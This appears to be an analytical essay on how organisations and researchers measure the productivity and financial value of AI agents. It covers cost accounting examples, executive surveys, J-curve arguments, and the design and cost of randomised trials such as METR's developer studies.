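An organisation can respond to a bottleneck by adding capacity where work piles up or by sending less work there. It can also change the order of the work. Suppose a job has six steps that each take ten minutes by hand, and an agent can do three of them. Instructing the agent and checking the result takes a person four minutes each time. If the three steps are scattered through the job, the person does this three times, so the job takes 42 minutes instead of 60. If the company can rearrange the job so that the three steps are consecutive, and one check at the end is enough, the job takes 34 minutes. Reordering the work therefore raises the saving from 30% to 43% without any improvement in the agent.

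In such a chain, it can even make sense to give the agent a step that a person does slightly better, because returning the work to a person midway adds another handover. But an error in the first step can then spread to the others before anyone checks.

In a theoretical paper on automating chains of tasks, Demirer, Horton and colleagues expect the larger gains from AI to come from reorganising production, including how jobs are designed. They expect these gains to arrive later than those from automating existing tasks. Most companies would have to reorganise work outside software as well, where the evidence is mainly companies' own accounts.

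*Working with AI*, published in November 2026, is one of the broader collections of such accounts. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies and covers about 300 uses of AI. Huxiu reports that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave them more rest.

These percentages count every use equally, so a tool that saves one team an hour a month counts as much as one that doubles sales. The share of uses that gave employees more rest may also be too low, because people have a reason to keep quiet about it. One executive found that staff didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them because they hoped to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Employees may greatly value the hours they keep for themselves, but those hours don't become finished work for the company.

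Anthropic's interviewees linked the most valuable uses to reorganisation, and there are reasons to believe them. Some law firms, for instance, now have junior lawyers review AI-written first drafts together with senior ones. Juniors used to develop their judgement partly by writing such drafts, so a firm that only automated the drafting could save time now but have fewer capable senior lawyers in ten years. Joint review therefore plausibly adds value beyond faster drafting. The link also fits what Wilmers and colleagues found inside Anthropic, where people's attention limits how much agent output they can use.

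The interviews can't establish that reorganising caused the value. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for their range and did not try to represent the economy. That is a sensible way to find out what companies are doing. To estimate the effect of reorganising, the researchers would also need to know what the same companies would have gained from AI without reorganising.

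Companies may reorganise around uses that have already proved valuable. If an insurer finds that an agent is very good at processing claims, it has a reason to rebuild its claims department around the agent. An interviewer who arrives a year later will find high value and reorganisation together, even though the value came first.

Good management could also lead companies both to reorganise and to get high value from an agent. Imagine 100 companies that all use the same agent, half of them well run. Of the 50 well-run companies, 40 reorganise, compared with ten of the other 50. Whether or not they reorganise, 60% of the well-run companies and 20% of the others get high value from the agent. That means 26 of the 50 companies that reorganised get high value (24 well-run ones and two others), compared with 14 of the 50 that didn't. An interviewer would find that companies that reorganised were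 almost twice as likely to get high value, even though reorganising had no effect.

Leaving out companies that stopped using Claude can add to the error, because some of them may have reorganised around it without success. A manager who has just spent six months restructuring a department also has reasons to call the result a success, perhaps especially when the interviewer works for the supplier. The bottleneck studies still give good reason to expect that reorganising helps, since faster coding alone produced so little finished work.

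Even a company that measures its results carefully can credit the agent with a gain that came from redesigning the process. Suppose an insurer introduces an agent and removes an unnecessary approval in the same month, and claims then take 30% less time to process. Removing the approval might have cut the time by 25% without any AI. To find out, the insurer would have to remove the approval in an office that doesn't have the agent.

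## From finished work to value for the organisation

An insurer that processes claims faster with an agent still has to work out whether it is better off. It can count as gains any extra output that customers pay for, better quality, avoided costs and new services it can sell. It then has to subtract what it spends on licences, computing, integration with its systems, training, supervision and rework, as well as the expected harm from errors, which is the number of additional errors multiplied by their average cost.

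### A time saving that loses money

Suppose 20 people at the insurer handle 24,000 claims a year (the figures are invented). An agent drafts their assessments and saves each person four hours a week, but they spend one of those hours checking and correcting the drafts. Over 46 working weeks, the team gains 2,760 hours. Staff cost $40 per hour worked, so the agent's supplier values the saving at $110,400 a year. The agent costs the insurer $75,000 a year, which seems to leave a gain of $35,400.

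The table lists only the money that the insurer gains or loses.

| Entry | Yearly amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output | $0 | Customers make the same number of claims |
| Better quality | $0 | No customer joins or stays because of the change |
| Avoided cost | $0 | The same 20 people draw the same salaries |
| New services | $0 | The insurer offers none |
| Licences and computing | −$30,000 | |
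| Integration | −$25,000 | One third of a $75,000 project |
| Training | −$8,000 | |
| Supervision and rework | $0 | The hours saved already exclude this time |
| Expected harm from errors | −$12,000 | 12 additional wrong payments at $1,000 each |
| Total | −$75,000 | |

The staff save 2,760 hours, but the insurer is $75,000 a year worse off. It pays its employees for a 40-hour week whether the claims take them 40 hours or 37. The insurer gains financially from the saved hours only when employees use them for work that it can sell or would otherwise have to pay for.

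Avoided costs could reverse the result. If the insurer also pays an outside firm $60 an hour to handle overflow claims, and its own staff take on 1,500 hours of that work, it avoids $90,000 and comes out $15,000 ahead. It breaks even at 1,250 hours, or 45% of the freed time. Leaving one vacancy unfilled would avoid $73,600, just short of the $75,000 needed to break even. The team has freed the equivalent of one and a half jobs, but the insurer can take the extra half off its payroll only if someone wants to work part-time.

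Organisations can also avoid costs outside the payroll. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The saving is the price of the software minus the cost of building the replacement and later maintaining it.

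### What becomes of freed time

Each person in the example gains 36 minutes a day. They can use the time to do more work or to do the same work better, the insurer can hire fewer people, or the time can become unrecorded slack.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook*, a Stanford report (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), examines what companies did with that time. It covers 51 deployments at 41 organisations, selected only if they were past the pilot stage, had been in regular use for at least three months and had a measured benefit. The cases therefore can't show how often AI projects succeed. Job cuts were the main staffing outcome in 45% of them. In the other 55%, the company avoided hiring, moved people to other work or kept the team as it was.

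Engineers at an education company saved 20 to 30% of their development time, and the chief executive leaned towards cutting staff. The technology chief argued that building the company's long list of planned features would bring in more money than the cuts, and the company used the time for that instead. At a company owned by a private equity firm, a reported productivity gain of 88% in coding led to a cut from seven developers to three. That company can see its saving in the payroll, while the education company has to wait for customers to pay for the new features.

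A six-person security team at a technology company used the time AI saved for better work. The team had been handling about 1,500 alerts a month, most of them false alarms. With AI sorting the alerts, it covered 40,000 a month with the working time of 1.5 people and spent the rest of its time on tasks such as searching for undetected intruders. At the old rate, 40,000 alerts would have taken 160 people. The company would never have hired that many, so pricing the work at 160 salaries would repeat the error Cunningham describes with his Cadillac tasks. The value lies in the attacks the team now stops, which the company can only estimate.

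An executive at the company said that AI replaces a person the company no longer needs to hire. This avoids a cost if the company would otherwise have hired someone, and the saving appears gradually. British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce told researchers that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

Slack is the hardest use of saved time to value. Some employees keep the time to themselves, as one executive in *Working with AI* discovered. Pereira and colleagues mention programmers who have more time to think while agents write code. If the extra time helps an employer keep good programmers, it saves recruitment costs, but few employers would attribute that saving to the agent.

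Companies may also plan to use the freed time but fail to do so. Genpact, which sells AI agents and related services, surveyed 2,005 executives. Mills's *Newsweek* article, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*, reports that 77% said their company had a defined approach to redeploying freed time. But 46% named difficulty using that time as an obstacle to measurable value, making it the most commonly named obstacle. Genpact benefits if companies conclude that they need help with this, and the article advertises a webinar that Genpact sponsors. The finding is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

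### Costs outside the project budget

When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned managing change, data quality or redesigning processes. The researchers call these "invisible costs", but the 77% is a share of difficulties, not of spending.

One of their cases shows where such costs arise. A logistics company received more than 100,000 invoices a year from repair shops, by email, fax and telephone, and seven people processed them full-time. Before the AI could do the work, someone had to sort through 750 invoice templates, many of them duplicates. Experienced staff reviewed thousands of the AI's results on top of their normal jobs and explained each mistake. The president checked progress every week, and two junior IT employees worked on the project from the first day. A budget that lists software and consultants would leave out all these hours,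 since the company was already paying the salaries.

The system went live after eight weeks, and two people now do the work of seven. The company puts the value at over $1 million. If that is a yearly figure, the five jobs would have to cost more than $200,000 each to account for it, so much of the value presumably comes from elsewhere, such as clearing the backlog. If the reported accuracy of 85% means that 15% of invoices need correcting, the two remaining employees each have about 30 to correct every working day. The company's president was happy to stop at 85% because the next improvement was worth less than moving people to another bottleneck.

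In 61% of the cases, the successful AI project followed a failed one. Companies usually leave the failure out when they calculate the return. Suppose a project costs $200,000 and brings in $300,000, a return of 50%. If the company had already spent $150,000 on a failed attempt, it has spent $350,000 to bring in $300,000. The company is right to ignore the $150,000 when deciding whether to keep the working system, because it can't get that money back. But another company deciding whether to start a similar project should include it, because it may well have to pay for a failure of its own.

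These figures come from interviews with executives and project leaders, supplemented by company documents. People who run a successful project may remember the technology as the easy part, and failed projects may have had technical problems that don't appear in this sample. Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures the benefits of AI for businesses. None of this undermines the list of hidden costs, which a manager can check against any project plan.

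### What executives report

Surveys of executives cover ordinary firms as well as successful projects. The most careful is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI. About nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and about as many reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

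These answers deserve to be taken seriously. For the American and British surveys, the researchers recruited executives by telephone, checked who they were and did not pay them, which avoids the impostors who fill in paid online surveys. In both countries, the firms' answers about sales and jobs have tracked national statistics for ten years. Their forecasts of their own sales and employment have also been fairly accurate.

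Executives who report the effect of AI have to estimate what sales per employee would have been without it. They chose from five answers, ranging from a large fall of over 5% to a large rise of over 5%. *Firm Data on AI* counts a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gives an average gain of 0.29% over the past three years. An executive whose firm had gained half a percent could easily have answered "no impact". If all 89% who reported no impact on productivity had in fact gained that much, the average gain would be about 0.7%.

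The forecast of 1.4% depends even more on this conversion. Only 12% of executives expected a large gain, but their answers, counted as 7.5% each, contribute 0.9 of the 1.4 percentage points. If their firms gain 15% instead, the average rises to 2.3%.

The survey is also a poor guide to agents. It counts a firm as using AI if it uses robots or image processing, and only 41% of firms used language models to generate text. Most of the three-year period came before capable agents existed. A low average over those years is evidence about how firms used AI at the time, which was usually lightly. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

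The answers also seem to conflict with the job cuts in 45% of Pereira and colleagues' cases. One reason is that they selected projects with measurable benefits, and a cut in team size is easy to measure. Another is that a company with thousands of employees can cut an invoice team from seven to two without visibly changing its total workforce.

Executives also give different answers depending on how researchers ask. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives in the United States around the end of 2025. The executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. For 2025, their direct estimates of the productivity gain averaged 1.8%, three times the 0.6% implied by subtracting the employment change from the revenue change. For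 2026, they expected a gain of 3.0% by the direct method and 1.8% by the indirect one.

Saving hours without turning them into revenue would produce this kind of difference. An executive may correctly observe that reports now take half the time, even though the company sells no more and employs as many people as before.

Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar contrast when they surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June 2026. Eight in ten of those who used AI in their work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. The respondents ranged from chief executives to individual employees, and some probably know little about their company's profit.

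The size of the effect may have changed even though the 37% did not, because an organisation whose gain rises from 1% of operating profit to 4% counts once in both years. Very large gains have not become more common either. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant, the same share as a year earlier.

Profit is also an incomplete measure of what AI contributes. If AI lets every insurer process claims more cheaply and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers receive the gain and profits stay the same. An insurer that adopted AI would have lost money if it had refused while its competitors adopted it, so its Y(1) − Y(0) is positive even though its profit has not changed. A survey question about profit is likely to miss this benefit. It could also miss losses, because executives who approved an AI budget have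 some reason to look for benefits.

In Genpact's survey, executives said that an average of 49% of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. This figure depends on what they had expected, so a company with modest expectations can report a higher share than an ambitious one that gained more. Only 15% said they had fully connected their AI spending to specific lines of profit and loss, so most lacked the accounting they would need to judge well whether their projects had delivered that value.

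### Delayed gains or small ones

Small effects so far could mean that the gains have yet to arrive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that we should expect this delay with technologies that have many uses, such as computers and AI. Firms first have to redesign processes and train staff before they benefit. National accounts measure this spending badly, so they understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later.

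Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in total. In the first year, ten of them stop serving customers to reorganise the work around AI. Measured output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have produced an improved process, which doesn't appear in the accounts. If that process is worth $1 million, the firm's true productivity hasn't changed.

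In the second year, all 100 serve customers again, and the improved process raises output to $10.3 million. Measured productivity rises by 14% from the first year, although output is only 3% above where it started. The reorganisation cost $1 million of lost output and brings in $300,000 a year, so it pays for itself in a little over three years. The firm gains $2 million if the process lasts ten years, but loses $400,000 if new models make it obsolete after two. Rapid progress in AI could therefore raise the gain or make firms reorganise again before the first reorganisation has paid for itself.

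Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, with the missing investments related to computer hardware and software included, total factor productivity in the United States (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. This is evidence that statistics can miss a great deal of investment, but it doesn't establish how large the gain from AI will be or when it will arrive.

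Firms that use AI show some signs of a J-shape. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites research on manufacturers that had short-term bottlenecks because new AI tools did not fit their existing practices. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies in the early stages of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than those without AI, while companies that used it deeply were about 6% more profitable. It finds no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. Only 5.7% of the companies were deep adopters in 2025, and two-thirds of the advanced adoption was in the technology sector. Successful companies may also have more money and talent to spend on AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use it.

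Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference between their two measures to a delay. The gain that executives perceived in 2025 was about the same size as the gain implied by their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026, which would fit revenue lagging by a year. But the 2026 figure was itself a forecast, and the same pattern would appear if executives were optimistic and the revenue never came. Tinkoff and colleagues give a reason for caution about such forecasts. In 2025, 32% of their respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

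The opposing view is that early results are small because the gain is small. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving on those costs. If AI cut the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy by 15%, for example, the total gain would be 0.75%. At the high end, the Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or about 16% over ten years. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but they disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on them. Since AI can now do many more tasks than it could when the economists made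 these estimates, the low figure looks harder to defend as an upper limit on what is possible, though it could still be close to what firms achieve.

Spending patterns also give the opposing view some support. The J-curve requires a large early investment, and most firms seem to be making a small one. According to Baslandze and colleagues, the median firm expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, and most AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. In Genpact's survey, only 9% of executives said their company had completed a significant change in how it operates. A firm that has bought subscriptions and changed nothing else has made no hidden investment that could pay off later. Even so, a small gain may be enough to justify the spending. Small firms expected to spend a median of $357 per employee. Saving half a percent of an employee's time would cover that if the employee costs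 $80,000 a year and the firm uses the time saved.

These spending figures leave out staff time. The logistics company's largest investment may well have been the hours its employees spent on templates and corrections, which an answer about AI spending would not have included. To distinguish between the two views, researchers would need to record these hours at many firms, including firms that later give up on AI, and then follow each firm's output and profit for several years.

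If gains are delayed, firms that put many hours into reorganising should fall behind at first and later overtake firms that put in few. If gains are small, the firms that put in many hours should never move far ahead. Better models complicate this test because they could improve results at every firm in the same year, which could be mistaken for the upward part of the J-curve. Researchers could therefore compare firms that use the same model in the same year but reorganised at different times. If gains are delayed, the firms that reorganised earlier should do better. Researchers would also have to allow for how well each firm is run.

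Part of the data already exists. Yotzov and colleagues match British executives' answers to their companies' published accounts and plan to repeat the AI questions twice a year. They would need to add a question about how many staff hours each firm has spent reorganising its work around AI.

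## How field studies are run and why they are costly

Even a field study of 16 people can take months and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and following many firms for several years would cost more. Much of the cost comes from estimating how the work would have gone without the AI tool. Either some participants have to do real work without a tool they may like, or researchers have to find people who don't have it yet and check that they are otherwise comparable.

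### Assigning tasks by chance

In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from a project they already worked on, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time. They reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

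*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer on average when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, whom METR paid more for accurate forecasts, were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

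The result compares average times:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A coin flip determined which tasks allowed AI, so the two sets of tasks should differ only by chance. With 246 tasks, chance differences can still affect the result. The AI tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for those forecasts reduced the difference in time from 34% to 19%. The developers also had to define each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't create an apparent gain by splitting a task into smaller ones.

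The comparison is fair if people submit the tasks they would have done anyway, finish them whether or not they are assigned to use AI, and don't let work on one task speed up or slow down another. It most often fails when people choose which tasks to submit, because they hold back those they would hate to do without AI. Forbidden AI use is easier to detect than missing tasks, and Becker and colleagues found three cases of it in 54 screen recordings.

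The researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings by hand, to the nearest ten seconds or so, but could use only 84 of those hours after removing broken or unreliable recordings. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen.

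The 143 hours made up 29% of the time worked, which implies about 490 hours in total and roughly $74,000 in pay at $150 an hour. That excludes the researchers' time. METR measured how early-2025 tools affected 16 people working on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

### Assigning workers or teams

A company can instead randomly choose which workers get an agent. Researchers can then see how a person's whole week changes, including which tasks they choose to do. This comparison assumes that people stay in their assigned group and that those with the agent don't affect those without it. The most common problem is that people don't stay in their group, either because they never use the agent they were given or because they find one of their own.

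*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial of this kind in which access to a coding assistant raised productivity by an average of 26% among 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives lower figures for the developers assigned to the tool at two of the companies: 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft, and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. If many of them ignored the tool, the effect on those who used it would be larger, which may explain part of the difference. The trial's researchers warned that the estimates were imprecise, that compliance was low and that other changes at the companies may have affected the results.

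Other randomised trials of coding tools have also had conflicting results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists findings ranging from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase. Results from imprecise trials can easily differ in this way even if the true effect is the same everywhere, because a real gain may be statistically significant in one trial but not in another.

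A standard rule of thumb shows how many participants a trial needs:

number in each group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Its size must be measured in the units that are randomly assigned, which may be tasks, workers or whole teams.

Suppose researchers want to detect a 20% change in the time per task. The time the same person takes varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 60% of the average, which is about what METR's confidence interval implies. The other numbers in this example are invented. Workers' usual speeds vary by 30%, including a 20% spread between teams. Each team has eight people, and each person does 18 tasks.

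| What the coin assigns | Standard deviation of what the trial compares | Number needed in both groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60% | 288 tasks | 16 |
| Workers | 33% | 88 workers | 88 |
| Teams | 22% | 40 teams | 320 |

Randomising teams takes 20 times as many people as randomising tasks. In a task trial, each developer works both with AI and without it, so a developer's speed affects both averages and cancels out when they are compared. In a team trial, a fast team is entirely in one group, so its speed affects only that group's average. Collecting more tasks from each team hardly helps, because a team that is consistently faster will be faster on those tasks too. Even with unlimited tasks per person, this trial would need 38 teams. Researchers can reduce the number of teams needed by measuring every team before the trial and comparing how much each one changes.

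If participants were paid METR's rate of $150 an hour and each task took two hours, pay would cost $86,400 for the task trial and about $1.7 million for the team trial. A company that studies its own staff already pays their salaries, but it has to withhold the agent from 160 people for the length of the trial.

Team trials assume that the teams don't affect one another. They most often fail because they have too few teams. With three teams in each group, the trial in the example could reliably detect only changes of about 50% or more. One resignation or one large contract could also decide the result.

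Randomising teams costs more than randomising tasks, but it can capture effects on colleagues that a task trial misses. As Lijo puts it, some apparent savings are time moved "from me to whoever finds my mistake". Suppose AI cuts a developer's time on a task from four hours to three, but the longer code takes a colleague an extra 30 minutes to review. The trial times only the developer, so it records a saving of one hour, while the team saves half an hour. Timing the colleague's own tasks wouldn't reveal the loss either, because the extra reviewing interrupts their AI and non-AI tasks alike and slows both groups equally.

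If a business is one person, a trial can randomise whole businesses and measure their revenue. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes such a trial of GPT-4 advice, delivered through WhatsApp, among 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The trial found no overall effect on revenue, although strong performers gained and weak ones lost. Larger employers have far fewer units to randomise.

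### Staggered rollouts and usage records

Companies often give a new tool to one group at a time, so researchers can compare groups that have it with groups still waiting. The customer-support study and Chen and Stratton's study of firms both relied on differences in timing. This design costs much less than a trial because companies don't have to withhold the tool from anyone for the sake of research.

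Suppose one office gets an agent in March and goes from 100 cases a week to 120, while an office still waiting for the agent goes from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is 10 cases a week, which is right if the first office would also have reached 110 without the agent. But suppose head office chose the first office because it had just hired experienced staff, who would have raised it to 115 anyway. Then the agent added only five. This is the most common way for a rollout study to fail, because managers have reasons for choosing which offices go first. Also, once every office has the agent, there are none left to compare with.

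A rollout can reveal changes in what people do as well as how much they produce. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot's staggered release in which open-source maintainers shifted their effort from managing projects to coding, a change that a trial timing a fixed list of coding tasks could not have found.

Rollout studies usually take their results from telemetry, which takes little extra effort to collect because the software records it anyway. Using it to measure productivity assumes that the recorded quantity rises and falls with useful output. This assumption most often fails because AI inflates the count. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but they took 19% longer to finish. A company that tracked lines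 of code per hour worked would have recorded this slowdown as a gain of about 24%.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) used the number of characters typed as a proxy for productivity. The count grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The difference may exist because people who were becoming busier were more likely to adopt AI.

Estimating productivity from such counts requires further assumptions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what this increase implies for a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, all of Kwa's models imply that output more than doubled. The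 conclusion is weaker if AI writes longer code to do the same job, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

Records also change when a company changes its software. During the two years that He and colleagues studied, the company started using Claude Code and dropped Cursor, and three new models came out. A rise in recorded use could therefore come from changes in how staff worked, the new models or a difference in what the two products log.

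Researchers don't agree on what to count either. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five, so two studies may well share none.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a larger version of its trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects did more than 800 tasks. The coin flip and the time reports worked as before, but many developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the results separately for the original and new developers.

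| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the trial didn't establish a gain in either group. METR called the estimates an unreliable signal and said the true gain was probably larger.

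Its main reason is that the trial was missing the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

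Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 27% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that the developer has already submitted.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the tasks that take longest by hand, the tasks they do finish will make work without AI look faster than it is.

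Task times had become hard to measure, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs has no obvious way to say how long each task took. If two tasks fill the same three hours and the developer reports three hours for each, the trial counts six hours. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with AI, for example because they wrote more tests or documentation, which a comparison of times does not measure.

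*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. Across the whole sample, AI made work 6% faster. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, which gives a speed-up of roughly 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. However, the missing tasks could have larger gains than anything in the sample, in which case even 20% would be too low.

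METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more. It judged that only a minority of people and tasks were missing from the data, which limits the error. But the missing people probably include the most active AI users, whom companies may most want to know about.

Repeating the trial with better pay would help, but the cost rises as agents improve. At METR's lower rate, the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $100 if the coin flip allowed AI and $1,000 if it didn't. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone a fixed task. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could choose tasks with the coin flip in mind. But half of the participants would have to give up AI completely, which would make recruitment even harder, and the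 trial would be less likely to detect an effect.

### How much faster people think they are

Surveys avoid most of these costs. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, such as how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to these questions were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

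Relying on a survey means assuming that people can judge what they would have achieved without AI, and that those who reply resemble those who don't. The early-2025 trial showed that people often can't judge this. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey replied, and METR reached many others through its staff's own networks. If people who are excited about AI are more likely to answer, the medians will be too high, even if everyone answers accurately.

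METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

About 70% of the respondents received an average of $200 each, so payments for the survey totalled roughly $49,000. That is about two-thirds of the total paid to developers in the early-2025 trial, for answers from more than 20 times as many people. The survey also covered many kinds of work, rather than only programming. But the trial detected a slowdown that none of its participants' average estimates suggested.

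No fixed correction turns reported gains into real ones, because people can overestimate or underestimate them. In an earlier experiment with freelance programmers, those with GitHub Copilot finished a simple, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save on simple tasks such as editing a sentence. Developers in METR's trial may have mistaken reduced effort for saved time, since some of them found work with AI less tiring.

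Satisfaction is also a poor measure of time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot and found that 86% were satisfied with it, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. A company that asks only whether staff like an agent could overestimate how much time it saves.

Surveys of ordinary workers find much smaller savings than METR's survey. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the past week reported working 3.8% less time on average, equivalent to 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of the users reported a change close to zero, and a few said AI made their work take longer. These results can be consistent with METR's threefold speed-up, because someone who works three times as fast on tasks that fill 6% of the week saves 4% of the week. The two surveys also had different respondents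 and questions, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

A company's survey of its own staff can be even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. METR advises companies that want to learn how much value employees have gained to prioritise surveying managers or productivity researchers over the employees themselves. Managers see more of what a team delivers, though a manager who bought the tool may not be a neutral judge of it.

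### The price of access

Researchers who want internal records need a company's permission, and the company may set conditions on what they can publish. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic shows how much work such research takes even when the company cooperates. METR set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff put in about 27 weeks of full-time work and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

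Anthropic gave METR access to records that outsiders almost never see. They included figures on training, computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

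Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

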